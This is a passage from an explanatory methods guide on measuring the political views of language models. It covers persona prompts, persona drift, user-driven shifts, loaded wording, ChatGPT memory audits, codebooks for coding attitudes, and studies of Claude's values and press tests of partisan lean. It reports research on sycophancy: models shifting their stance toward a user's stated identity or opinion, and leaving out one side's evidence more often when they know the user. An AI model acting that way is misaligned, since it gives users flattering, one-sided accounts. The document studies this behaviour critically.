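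The researchers also reworded the test prompt, which moved Mistral's average persona by 1.51 points on the social axis. This was more than the left-libertarian label moved it, so the size of that label's effect could easily depend on the prompt's wording. For Llama 3.1 70B, rewording made a difference of 0.54 points, compared with 7.18 for the right-authoritarian label, a shift far too large for the wording to explain.

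The study can't show whether personas make a model less reserved. The test offers only four degrees of agreement and disagreement, so the model couldn't give a balanced answer with or without a persona.

The researchers also sorted the characters by theme. Those connected with history gave answers further to the left, especially on regulating companies and on treating water and land as goods for sale. Those connected with business gave answers further to the right. Some of the paper's example personas also contain political cues, such as "A socialist historian from Oxford, England" and a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism. Bernardelle and colleagues point out that such cues prevent them from isolating the effect of an occupation, so the results don't establish that the models portray historians as left-wing. A crossed design would pair the historian with each political view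 in turn.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, though a small test of GPT-5.1 produced shifts in similar directions.

### Does the persona last?

A model may express its assigned persona more fully at the start of a conversation than twenty messages later. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and included a control with no persona. They wrote each persona in three formats, as text, as ratings on a seven-point scale, and as a paraphrase.

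In one experiment, each model described a workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Claude, GPT 5.1 and Gemini then rated all the descriptions, including their own, using the observer's version of the questionnaire. They did not see the assigned personas. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

| Persona | Average self-rating | Average observer rating |
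|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 20.0 |

Without a persona, the models' self-reports indicated moderate symptoms, but observers could barely detect them in the models' writing. A researcher who assumed the default assistant would score near zero would have misjudged how much each persona changed the score.

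In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner, and the researchers collected self-ratings and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings changed by 0.2 points or less for all three personas. The observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and by 2.4 for the moderate one. For the high-symptom persona, the drop was 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 in Claude.

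The steady self-ratings are weaker evidence of a stable persona than they seem. The persona prompt was still in the model's context at turn 18 and described the kind of symptoms the questionnaire asks about, so the model could score consistently by restating its instructions. In its free text, the model had to express the character without being asked to, and the character faded. Some of that decline may have other causes, since a neutral chat can drift to subjects that offer few chances to show symptoms, and the three raters agreed less on the later turns.

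The study also reports that the persona explained about 90 percent of the variation in scores, while the wording of the persona explained under 1 percent. The personas were designed to be far apart, which inflates their share. Wording still had a large effect on the moderate persona, which rated itself 21.1 when described in text and 15.1 when described with scale ratings. The high-symptom persona rated itself higher when described with scale ratings (30.1 against 28.2), so the two differences partly cancelled out in the overall figure.

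These are self-descriptions, and political personas may not fade at the same rate. But the experiment is easy to adapt. A researcher can assign a socialist persona, hold a neutral conversation, and then ask for both a rating and a short essay on compulsory voting, a topic the persona prompt doesn't mention. If the ratings stay the same while the essays become more balanced, a closed questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

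### Reporting the results

A profile should give the default assistant's answers first and the persona results separately, as a range around them. For the invented examples above, the profile would list the 85 percent of answers without a persona that were balanced or declined, then the range of average attitudes across the four combinations of politics and nationality, from −1.3 for the right-wing American to 1.5 for the left-wing Australian. It should also include the empty persona's results, which show how much of the shift from the default would occur with any persona.

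Averaging the personas into one score hides these differences, and the score depends on who is in the sample. The four personas average 0.4, which looks like mild support for compulsory voting, but the two Americans alone average −0.4, which looks like mild opposition from the same model. A very large sample doesn't solve the problem. Bernardelle and colleagues call their 200,000 characters a stress test because the collection doesn't mirror any real population, so an average over it doesn't describe any group of users.

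The range of a model's answers across personas also depends on the sample, since a set of 200,000 personas will include more extreme ones than a set of eight. Two models' ranges are comparable only if both played the same personas, described in the same words. The report should name the personas at each end of the range.

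## How the user and the conversation change the answers

A model with no assigned persona can still change its answer on compulsory voting after learning something about the user. Its context, meaning what it has read about the user and the topic, tends to contain several cues at once. For example, a user who complains about "forced voting" expresses an opinion, uses a loaded term and perhaps hints at a political affiliation. To find out which of these cues affects the answer, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in only one of them.

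| Part of the context | Two versions to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity | "I'm a retired farmer" / "I'm a student" | The question, with no opinion in either version |
| User's opinion | A short text for compulsory voting / one against it | The facts cited, with no clue to who wrote the text |
| Terms | "Compulsory voting" / "forced voting" | The rest of the sentence |
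| Premises | "Since turnout is falling…" / "Since many voters know little about politics…" | The question that follows |
| Stored memory | On / off | The account, the question and the day |
| Earlier turns | A related conversation / an unrelated one of equal length | The final question |
| Language | English / Swedish | The country the question is about |

Each pair also needs a neutral version, because a gap between two loaded prompts doesn't show which of them moved the answer.

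### Separating who the user is from what the user thinks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards the views of its user. Fu and colleagues separated two possible triggers for it by testing 13 models on 450 policy questions. For each question, they wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, a higher minimum wage raised low earners' pay by 20 percent, while 12 percent of small businesses moved away. The model had to comment on the item under four conditions:

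| | No opinion given | Opinion given |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity given** | News item only | News item and an opinion text with no identity markers |
| **Identity given** | News item and a description of the user | News item, description, and an opinion text in that user's voice |

The descriptions covered nine groups of American voters identified by the Pew Research Center. For the opinion-only condition, GPT-4.1 wrote 900 texts, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on each item. The researchers told it not to mention religion, occupation, age or place, or use phrases such as "as a conservative". They searched all 900 texts for such markers and read 50 of them.

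Three models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, rated every response from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The shift for a condition is its score minus the score for the news item alone. A model's gap, which measures how far it follows its users, is its average shift for right-leaning users or texts minus its average shift for left-leaning ones. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion, so it moved against the opinions users voiced. A test that used only voiced opinions would have made it look resistant to its users. Llama 3.3 70B followed opinion more than identity, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6. Across the 13 models, the rankings by identity gap and by opinion gap correlated at −0.76.

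The political content of the descriptions probably explains much of the identity effect. The description of "Faith and Flag Conservatives" includes the group's support for Donald Trump and abortion restrictions and its preference for military strength over diplomacy, so a model given this description doesn't need to infer the user's politics from age or religion.

When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the average shift, ignoring direction, was between 3.8 and 7.1 points depending on the model. Adding the shifts from each alone would have predicted 6.6 to 10.5. The shortfall remained even when identity and opinion pointed the same way. A scale that stops at 10 would cause some of it, since a response already near the end can't move much further.

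Cases where identity and opinion conflict are harder to interpret. When a "Committed Conservative" sent a left-leaning text, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved right by almost 7 points, as if the identity had outweighed the opinion. But GPT-4.1 had rewritten the opinions for this condition in each user's voice, which could change what the texts argued. One supposedly right-leaning text about family leave, written for a left-wing user, ends with the question of whether it is time to make paid leave "a right, not a favor". Reusing the texts without identity markers would have avoided this problem.

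Fu and colleagues repeated all four conditions on five models that had been given political personas. The persona explained between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in the models' stance, but having a persona explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far users moved a model. A model told to be a conservative therefore starts further right, but a user can still move it about as far as they could without the persona.

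The scores are better for comparing conditions than for describing single responses. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B told a conservative user that air-quality rules can burden small businesses, then suggested a more balanced approach that considered both the environment and the local economy. The judges scored this response +8.5 on average, in a band meant for responses that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. On 100 responses to users with both an identity and an opinion, the judges' scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

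### Biographies, terms and premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a user's stated ideology separately from that of demographic details. They placed a short user biography before questions from national election surveys and varied ideology, race, gender, age and education independently, which gave 2,700 profiles. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" moved the average answer by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with the other models in between. The other attributes had small and inconsistent effects. This supports the view that the explicit politics in Fu and colleagues' descriptions caused most of the effect they found.

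The biographies could lead a model to answer for the person described instead of giving its own view. The prompt reads "I am a Black man in my 40s", adds the user's education and ideology, and goes straight to "Do you favor, oppose…". Adding "What is your own view?" to half of the prompts would show how often that happens.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. The researchers left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this part of the analysis because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the biography prompts. It also failed more often when the user was conservative. Even with enough usable answers, uneven refusals could misrepresent how a model treats the two groups.

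The same study tested terms and premises on ten models, with topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. To test terms, it asked the same question in two vocabularies. One version asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other referred to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". To test premises, it used separate statements, such as the claim that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages.

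This table shows how many points on the five-point scale the answers shifted towards the side the wording favoured. Each range runs from the least to the most affected model.

| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, seven open-weight models | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| Terms, three closed models | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Premises, seven open-weight models | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
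| Premises, three closed models | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

The results for loaded terms are the most convincing. Agreeing with either version of a question means taking the same side, so a model's tendency to agree too readily affects both versions equally and cancels out. In multiple choice, the open-weight models switched sides on 24 percent of the pairs and the closed models on 7 percent. In free text, the rates were lower, at 9.8 and 1.2 percent, though the figure for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which judge scored the texts. But loaded terms also make claims, as "unprovoked" does about how the war began, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to an argument. Each version of the Ukraine question also changes two expressions at once, and changing them one at a time would show which one affects the answers.

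The multiple-choice figures for premises don't cancel out agreement bias. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted disagreement with the statement about wages as a pro-immigration answer, so a model that picks "agree" for both statements scores 4 on one and 2 on the other. This produces a premise effect of 2 points even if the model would agree with almost anything. The researchers therefore describe the result as a difference in agreement and not purely as a change in policy stance.

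The free-text premise questions have a different problem because they request an explanation of a disputed claim, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A response that explains this claim will read as anti-immigration regardless of what the model would write if asked about immigration policy. The large effects show that models often accept a premise without challenging it, which matters to users but is a narrower finding than a change of position. Asking the same policy question after each premise would measure that change more directly.

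Wording that favoured the designated "pro" side of a topic moved answers by 0.74 points compared with the neutral survey questions, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. The imbalance is approximate because the survey questions weren't exact neutral versions of the loaded ones, but detecting it required some neutral version for comparison.

### What stored memory adds

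Real users rarely begin with a paragraph about their politics, but a chat product may have stored details from their earlier conversations. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested this on 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. The users installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to send ChatGPT questions about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. The researchers also asked the users about their politics but never passed those answers to ChatGPT.

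The extension ran each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers came from runs with memory on.

The repeated answers without memory are necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If the researchers had asked once with memory and once without, they would have found a difference for nearly every user and could have mistaken chance for personalisation. Two answers with memory off, from the same account, show how large a difference arises without it. The effect of memory is whatever remains after subtracting that:

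effect of memory = average gap between an "on" and an "off" answer − average gap between two "off" answers

The same account with memory off is a better baseline than another user's account or the API, which would differ in more than memory. ChatGPT may still have access to the user's name and approximate location, but these are the same in all four answers.

The effect of the memory setting was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Princeton CITP describes this as 20 percent more than the usual variation between answers, which implies that two answers in the same setting typically differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect was largest for local election news, at 0.24. On those questions, 38 percent of pairs of answers from different memory settings differed by at least a point, compared with 24 percent of pairs from the same setting.

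The audit's 0.12 measures how far apart the answers are, which could increase without the answers becoming more partisan. The figure is therefore not enough to show that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, which is how the audit's summary presents it. If memory only made the answers more erratic, the gap between "on" and "off" answers would grow even though their averages stayed equal. Comparing the two "on" answers with each other would test for this.

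A separate measure of direction is less affected by that problem, because random movement in both directions averages out. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They were at least a point closer to that party in 19 percent of comparisons and at least a point further away in 14 percent. For most users and questions, then, memory made little difference. The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican result alone was not statistically clear.

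Turning memory on reduced the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first, from 56 to 48 percent. This result doesn't depend on AI judges. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open recommendation.

These effects are far smaller than those in the prompt experiments, but the situations differ. Fu and colleagues gave each model an explicit political description and asked for an opinion, while many of the Princeton questions were factual and some users' stored conversations may have contained no politics. The Princeton researchers also warn that their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change as they refine the methods and data.

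### Earlier turns in the same conversation

To test how an earlier turn affects the answer, researchers keep the final question fixed and change what comes before it. They can let the model write its own earlier replies, which is realistic but gives each run a different history. They can also insert the same prepared replies in every run, which controls the history but makes the model continue a conversation it didn't write. A study can use both methods.

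In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) let seven models write their own replies. They first asked the model to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked, "In the current state of this interaction, what, if anything ..." In the three comparison conditions, the model first wrote about the Roman Empire, first wrote about consciousness as a concept, or received the final question immediately. Another model judged whether each of 50 answers per condition claimed an experience.

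| Model | No earlier turn | After Roman history | After ideas about consciousness | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |

A single earlier turn reversed the answer in most of these models, which are now at least a year old. Claude 4 Opus claimed an experience every time even without the exercise, but did so far less often after writing about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that explicitly mentioning consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer. They also sorted answers into only two categories, so an answer that professed uncertainty counted as not reporting an experience.

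The models may have been following the exercise's instructions, which were to stay with "the present state" and avoid third-person explanations. A flat denial would come close to breaking those rules. Their training data also includes plenty of human writing about meditation, which the exercise resembles. A better comparison would give equally strict instructions to describe the present state of something other than the model, such as a candle flame.

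Berg and colleagues respond to the objection that the models are role-playing mainly with an experiment on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They identified patterns in its internal activity associated with deception and role play, then weakened or strengthened them after the exercise. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 percent of runs with the patterns weakened and 16 percent with them strengthened. They argue that if the claims were role play, strengthening the patterns should have made the claims more frequent. They concede that a model could imitate human self-descriptions without representing this internally as role play, in which case weakening the patterns wouldn't stop the imitation.

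In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used a similar exercise before 51 yes-or-no questions and found a smaller effect. They asked each question about the model and about humans, and recorded the average probability of "Yes".

| Model | About itself: usual prompt | About itself: after the exercise | About humans: usual prompt | About humans: after the exercise |
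|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

A few questions accounted for most of the rise, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states, which is close to what the exercise tells it to do. Another reason for doubt is that Qwen and Llama also became much less sure that humans are conscious, so the exercise may have made their yes-or-no answers less definite in general. Kaiser and Enderby tested different models and asked a different kind of question, so their results limit how far the original finding generalises but don't refute it.

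In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) examined whether the answers stay the same when the exercise is repeated. They collected 30 answers from Gemini to each of 12 questions and measured how much the answers to each question differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.34 for questions about the model's experience, 0.19 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.11 for questions with a checkable answer. But only the questions about experience followed the exercise, so their higher score could be due to the exercise, the subject, or both. Asking about free will after the exercise, and about experience without it, would help separate the two effects.

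Researchers can use the same approach on political topics. Before asking a model about compulsory voting, they might have it discuss low turnout in one condition and bread-making in another, for the same number of turns. Discussing low turnout raises a consideration in favour of compulsory voting without anyone voicing an opinion. The bread-making condition shows how much the answer changes merely because the question comes later in a conversation. Undirected conversation can also change answers. For example, copies of a model answered worldview questions differently after a long conversation with each other.

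### Changing the language

The effect of language is hard to isolate because language usually changes with the country. Researchers can cross the two, as they do with persona attributes, by asking about Swedish and American elections in both Swedish and English.

Translation can also change a term's connotations. The usual word for compulsory voting may sound neutral in one language and coercive in another, and the results on loaded terms suggest that this could change an answer. At least two people should translate each item independently, and someone who hasn't seen the original should translate it back. The gap between answers to two Swedish translations then serves as a baseline, much like the repeated answers in the Princeton audit. If that gap is as large as the one between Swedish and English, the study has found an effect of wording.

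Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used only English to avoid these complications. They found nearly equal framing effects in the three countries, but this doesn't show that the effects would be equal across languages.

### Fault or proper adjustment

The word "sycophancy" implies that a model is wrong to adapt to its user. The best argument for that view is that people who disagree may get different accounts of the same facts, each of which seems to independently confirm what they already believe. Fu and colleagues' judges flagged responses for leaving out one side's facts or arguments in 9 percent of cases when the model had no information about the user, 20 percent when it had a description of the user, and 28 percent when the user had stated an opinion. A model can be tactful without omitting evidence. Users who haven't stated an opinion may also be less likely to suspect that the response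 was adapted to them.

But good advisers take account of the person they are advising. In one of the Princeton questions, the user names the cost of living as their main concern and asks whom to support for the Senate in Texas. A response that ignored that concern would be worse. Fu and colleagues also told each model that it was writing for a user with a particular background, which the model could reasonably treat as an instruction to use that background. They point out that guesses based on a group can be statistically sound but ignore how individuals differ.

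Whether a model's answer should change with the user depends on the question. A nurse on night shifts and a pensioner should get different answers about how much trouble compulsory voting would cause them, but the same answer about whether it raises turnout. A harder case is whether compulsory voting is just. A model might reasonably start with the arguments each user cares about most, but if it tells one that the policy is just and the other that it is unjust, its verdict depends on the audience.

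Researchers can record these differences separately by giving coders pairs of answers written for opposite users, with the user information removed. The coders mark whether the two answers contradict each other on facts, reach opposite conclusions, or differ only in emphasis. Contradictory facts are a fault on either view, since at least one user has been misinformed. The Princeton results appear to show mostly differences in emphasis, which is where the two views differ most. Putting a user's concerns first can be helpful in one conversation but, over many conversations, can leave that user with a one-sided picture of an election.

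## Coding answers by topic and attitude

To build a profile from a model's written answers, coders have to decide which topic each answer addresses and which side it takes. The answer "Voting matters, but fining people who stay at home seems harsh" could be coded as opposition to compulsory voting, opposition to fines alone, or a balanced position. A codebook gives rules for such cases in advance, so that different coders code the same answer the same way.

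### The unit and the topic

The unit is the piece of text that the coder labels, which can be a whole answer, one turn in a conversation, or a single claim (the smallest piece of text that someone could agree or disagree with). Whole answers suit a study of what readers take away. Turns suit interviews, where a model may express uncertainty at first and take a side when pressed. Claims suit a study of reasons, but a count of claims depends on how finely the coder divides the text. A model that gives three short reasons for compulsory voting and one long, decisive reason against it would look supportive in such a count. Researchers can avoid this by coding the conclusion of the whole answer separately from its claims.

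Each topic needs wording that gives support and opposition a fixed meaning. The label "compulsory voting" is too loose, because one coder might read "Compulsory voting raises turnout" as support, although many opponents would accept that claim. If the topic is "The law should require citizens to vote in national elections", support means favouring such a law, and the claim about turnout belongs to a separate, factual topic. The wording should also name the country when the answer could depend on it. An answer that compulsory voting works in Australia but would not suit the United States counts as support for the Australian law and opposition to an American one.

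Reversed items need a rule for converting agreement into opposition, and vice versa. For example, agreement that the law should leave citizens free not to vote should be coded as opposition to compulsory voting. Without a rule, coders have to work this out each time and will sometimes get it wrong.

### A scheme for attitudes

This scheme has six codes. The examples are invented.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
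|---|---|---|
| Support | The text favours the proposition | "Voting should be a legal duty, as long as people may hand in a blank ballot." |
| Opposition | The text rejects the proposition | "The state has no business forcing anyone to vote." |
| Balance | The text gives reasons on both sides and favours neither | "A legal duty raises turnout but limits the freedom to abstain." |
| Professed uncertainty | The speaker claims not to know which side is right | "I don't know whether voting should be compulsory." |
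| Refusal | The speaker declines to take a side or do the task, and gives no arguments | "I don't comment on political questions." |
| Off-topic | The text does not address the proposition | "Polling stations usually close in the evening." |

Many studies use a single scale from strong opposition to strong support, with 0 as the midpoint. On such a scale, a model that says it is uncertain about everything and one that argues both sides of everything would both score 0. These studies either score refusals as 0 too or exclude them from the data.

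Only answers coded as support or opposition get a separate code for strength, for example 1 for hedged, 2 for plain and 3 for emphatic. "I lean slightly towards making it a duty" would be coded as support with a strength of 1. If two coders agree on the direction but not the strength, their direction codes are still usable.

Boundary rules cover answers that fall between codes. Conditional support counts as support, normally with a strength of 1. An answer that gives reasons for only one side counts as taking that side, even if it never states a conclusion. Uncertainty about a fact doesn't make the whole answer uncertain, since an answer can support compulsory voting while expressing doubt that it would change election results.

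Disclaimers need their own coding rule because a model may write that it cannot express an opinion and then argue one side or both, as Röttger and colleagues found. Coders can record the disclaimer in a yes-or-no field and code the arguments as usual. Otherwise, some coders will mark these answers as refusals and others as balanced, so the profile will depend on who coded them.

### Whose view a sentence gives

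A poll answer normally gives the respondent's own view, but a model's text often contains views from several sources. Each claim therefore needs a code for whose view it expresses: the assistant's own, an assigned persona's, a third party's, or the user's repeated back. Coding a view as the assistant's own means only that the text presents it that way.

Suppose a user has told a model that voting should be compulsory and has asked it to reply as a libertarian columnist. The model writes this invented paragraph:

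> You've said the law should make everyone vote. Some campaigners agree, because they think politicians would listen more to the poor, and several unions want a legal duty too. As your columnist, I call compulsory voting an abuse of state power. Speaking as myself, I lean slightly against it, because people should be free to stay at home.

| Claim | Voice | Attitude | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
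| The law should make everyone vote | User | Support | 2 |
| Campaigners favour it because politicians would listen more to the poor | Third party | Support | 2 |
| Several unions want a legal duty | Third party | Support | 2 |
| Compulsory voting is an abuse of state power | Persona | Opposition | 3 |
| People should be free to stay at home | Assistant | Opposition | 1 |

Without the voice field, the paragraph seems to lean towards compulsory voting, because it contains three supportive claims and two opposed ones. The voice field shows that all three supportive claims came from other people, while the assistant's own position is mild opposition and the persona's is strong opposition.

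Claims that a model attributes to third parties still belong in the data. If a model quotes only campaigners for compulsory voting, its readers get one side of the argument, even if the model never states a view of its own. A study of what users read should therefore count claims from every source, while a profile of the default assistant should report the assistant's own claims separately.

The codebook also needs rules for deciding whose position a sentence expresses. Coders attribute a sentence with no stated source to whoever is speaking at that point, which is the persona if the model is in character. They code "You're right that voting should be a duty" as the position of both the user and the speaker. They code "Many people believe that voting should be a duty" as the position of the third party only, unless the speaker goes on to endorse it.

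### Piloting, revising and freezing

A pilot shows where the coding rules are unclear. Two coders independently code perhaps 50 answers drawn from every model and condition, then discuss each disagreement. For example, one coder might mark "Voting is a civic duty" as support for compulsory voting, while the other marks it as off-topic. The revised codebook could specify that a moral duty does not count as a legal one unless the text connects them. The coders then need to test the revised codebook on new answers, because its rules were written to resolve disagreements about the first batch.

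OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar process for a grader model. OpenAI repeatedly refined the grader's definitions and instructions, and used reference answers, written as examples of objective replies, to check its scores.

Once the pilot stops turning up new problems, the researcher freezes the codebook by giving it a version number and making no further changes. The codebook should be frozen before anyone sees the results for each model, because knowing that a rule would make one model look more conservative may make it harder to judge the rule fairly. For the same reason, coders shouldn't see which model wrote an answer. If a serious gap appears later, the researcher can fix it but has to recode all earlier answers under the new rule.

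### Finding the reasons that models repeat

A fixed codebook captures the reasons its makers thought of. Researchers can also derive the categories from the answers. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Tropes* for the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They asked six models to answer from the perspective of a person with one given characteristic, such as being far left, aged 65 or from Brazil. They combined 21 characteristics with 20 wordings of the request, half of them closed and half open. This gave 420 variations of each proposition and 156,240 answers in total.

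The researchers searched about 70,000 open answers for recurring reasons. For each proposition, they separated the supporting answers from the opposing ones and split them into sentences. A program converted each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists, and a clustering algorithm grouped the sentences whose lists were close together. The researchers dropped groups of fewer than ten sentences and any group that held more than half of the sentences on its side. They chose the sentence nearest the centre of each remaining group to represent it, then used GPT-4o mini to remove groups whose representative sentence contained no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition". This left 584 recurring justifications, which the researchers call tropes.

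Most of the tropes appeared in the answers of at least two models. On questions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under every political orientation, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances. Another 79 appeared under two orientations. Closed answers, however, had differed sharply between the same political personas. Wright and colleagues conclude that models repeat similar justifications even when their stances differ.

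That conclusion is about personas whose overall politics differ, and it doesn't show that models use the same reason for and against the same proposition. The researchers separated supporting from opposing answers before looking for groups, so the far-left and far-right personas that shared the marijuana argument were almost certainly on the same side of that question. One reason can serve both sides, although the researchers thought this unlikely. For example, "voting is a civic duty" can support a law requiring people to vote, or the objection that a duty means little once the state enforces it. Clustering all the answers together and comparing their attitudes afterwards would find such cases.

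The tropes also cover only 20,597 of about 570,000 sentences (less than 4 percent), so the overlap is among the models' most repetitive sentences. Sentences can also be close in meaning but take different sides. A model that checked the groups labelled 6.4 percent of sentences as opposing the trope meant to represent them.

Wright and colleagues also measured how far each model's open answers differed from its closed ones. They calculated the shares of "agree", "disagree" and "none" in each format and took the total variation distance:

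distance = ½ × (|difference in agree| + |difference in disagree| + |difference in none|)

If the closed answers split 80–20–0 and the open ones 30–40–30, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5. Left-leaning personas had much smaller distances than the others, which the researchers interpret as stronger evidence of a left-leaning default. But "none" included both refusals and neutral answers, so the larger distances could partly reflect models refusing to write as a far-right person in free text. A separate refusal code would have shown how often that happened.

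### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) applied content analysis to real conversations. They randomly sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation and not mainly facts. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values it found in each, in its own words, and the researchers sorted the resulting 3,307 AI values into a hierarchy with five broad groups at the top.

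A value in this study is a consideration that appears to guide a response, such as "transparency" or "human agency". Unlike a stated position, a value need not favour either side of a topic. For example, a model could appeal to fairness to defend compulsory voting or to attack it. Claude raised "human agency" unusually often in conversations about the ethics of technology, and "historical accuracy" in those about controversial events, but these results don't show which positions it took.

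Huang and colleagues coded users' values separately from Claude's, counting only explicitly stated values for users but also implied ones for Claude. The averages of 1.48 values per conversation for users and 4.0 for Claude therefore aren't evidence that Claude expresses more values than people do. Keeping separate lists made it possible to measure how often the same value appeared on both sides, which was 20.1 percent of the time in conversations where Claude supported the user's values and 1.2 percent where it strongly resisted them.

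The coding doesn't fully separate Claude's values from the user's. If Claude endorsed a user's value and helped the user achieve it, that counted as Claude's value too. For example, writing a good wedding speech about family loyalty at a user's request could add "family loyalty" to Claude's list. The results therefore partly measure what users wanted help with.

Another code recorded how Claude responded to the user's values, in seven categories from strong support to strong resistance, including one for conversations where the user expressed no clear values. Claude showed strong support in 28.2 percent of all conversations, mild support in 14.5 percent and strong resistance in 3.0 percent. Excluding the 35.7 percent where the user expressed no clear values raises total support from 43 to 66 percent. Any codebook with a "not applicable" category needs a rule about whether those cases count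 in the percentages.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, merged the 3,307 values into a fixed list of 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations across three models and 20 languages. A fixed list makes comparisons safer because the coder has to consider every value before marking it absent, whereas a value may be missing from a free list because the coder didn't think of it.

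After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values, the researchers found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, and Opus 4.7 was more cautious. The differences between models were small, and every model's average on each of the four main dimensions was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the overall average. Those dimensions captured only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values from one conversation to another.

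### Three ways to code political answers

Two studies can reach different conclusions about political bias from identical answers because their codebooks define bias differently. Three coding schemes from 2025 and 2026 show how much the definition matters.

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested six models. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the *Post* asked more than two dozen questions, used a method from earlier research at Stanford and Dartmouth, and requested 30-word answers with personalisation switched off. Journalists then coded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. This table combines the shares in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* with the model versions in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is the "only left" share minus the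 "only right" share.

| Model | Only left | Both | Only right | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

Grok and Gemini had the same net lean, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in 73 percent of its answers and varied which side it gave. The two models are equally biased if bias means leaning one way across many topics, but Grok is far more biased if it means giving a user only one side of an issue.

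The 30-word limit probably increased the number of one-sided answers, since a model that would normally write three balanced paragraphs has to leave most of them out, though Gemini's results show that two sides can fit. The scheme also doesn't separate reporting a view from endorsing it. It would code both "Opponents say that the death penalty kills innocent people" and "I oppose the death penalty" as left-leaning, although only the second presents a view as the model's own.

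The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. For example, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, saying that this could strengthen the economy. Under the *Post*'s scheme, including such an argument helps an answer count as balanced. The objection is weaker for the death penalty, a moral dispute that scientific consensus can't settle. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against it although most Americans have long supported it, which doesn't make it right. A codebook should therefore specify which topics call for two sides before coding begins.

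Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the newspaper's view that the chatbots' leanings can conflict with the companies' promises. Whether they do depends partly on how the companies define bias. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their definitions the previous autumn.

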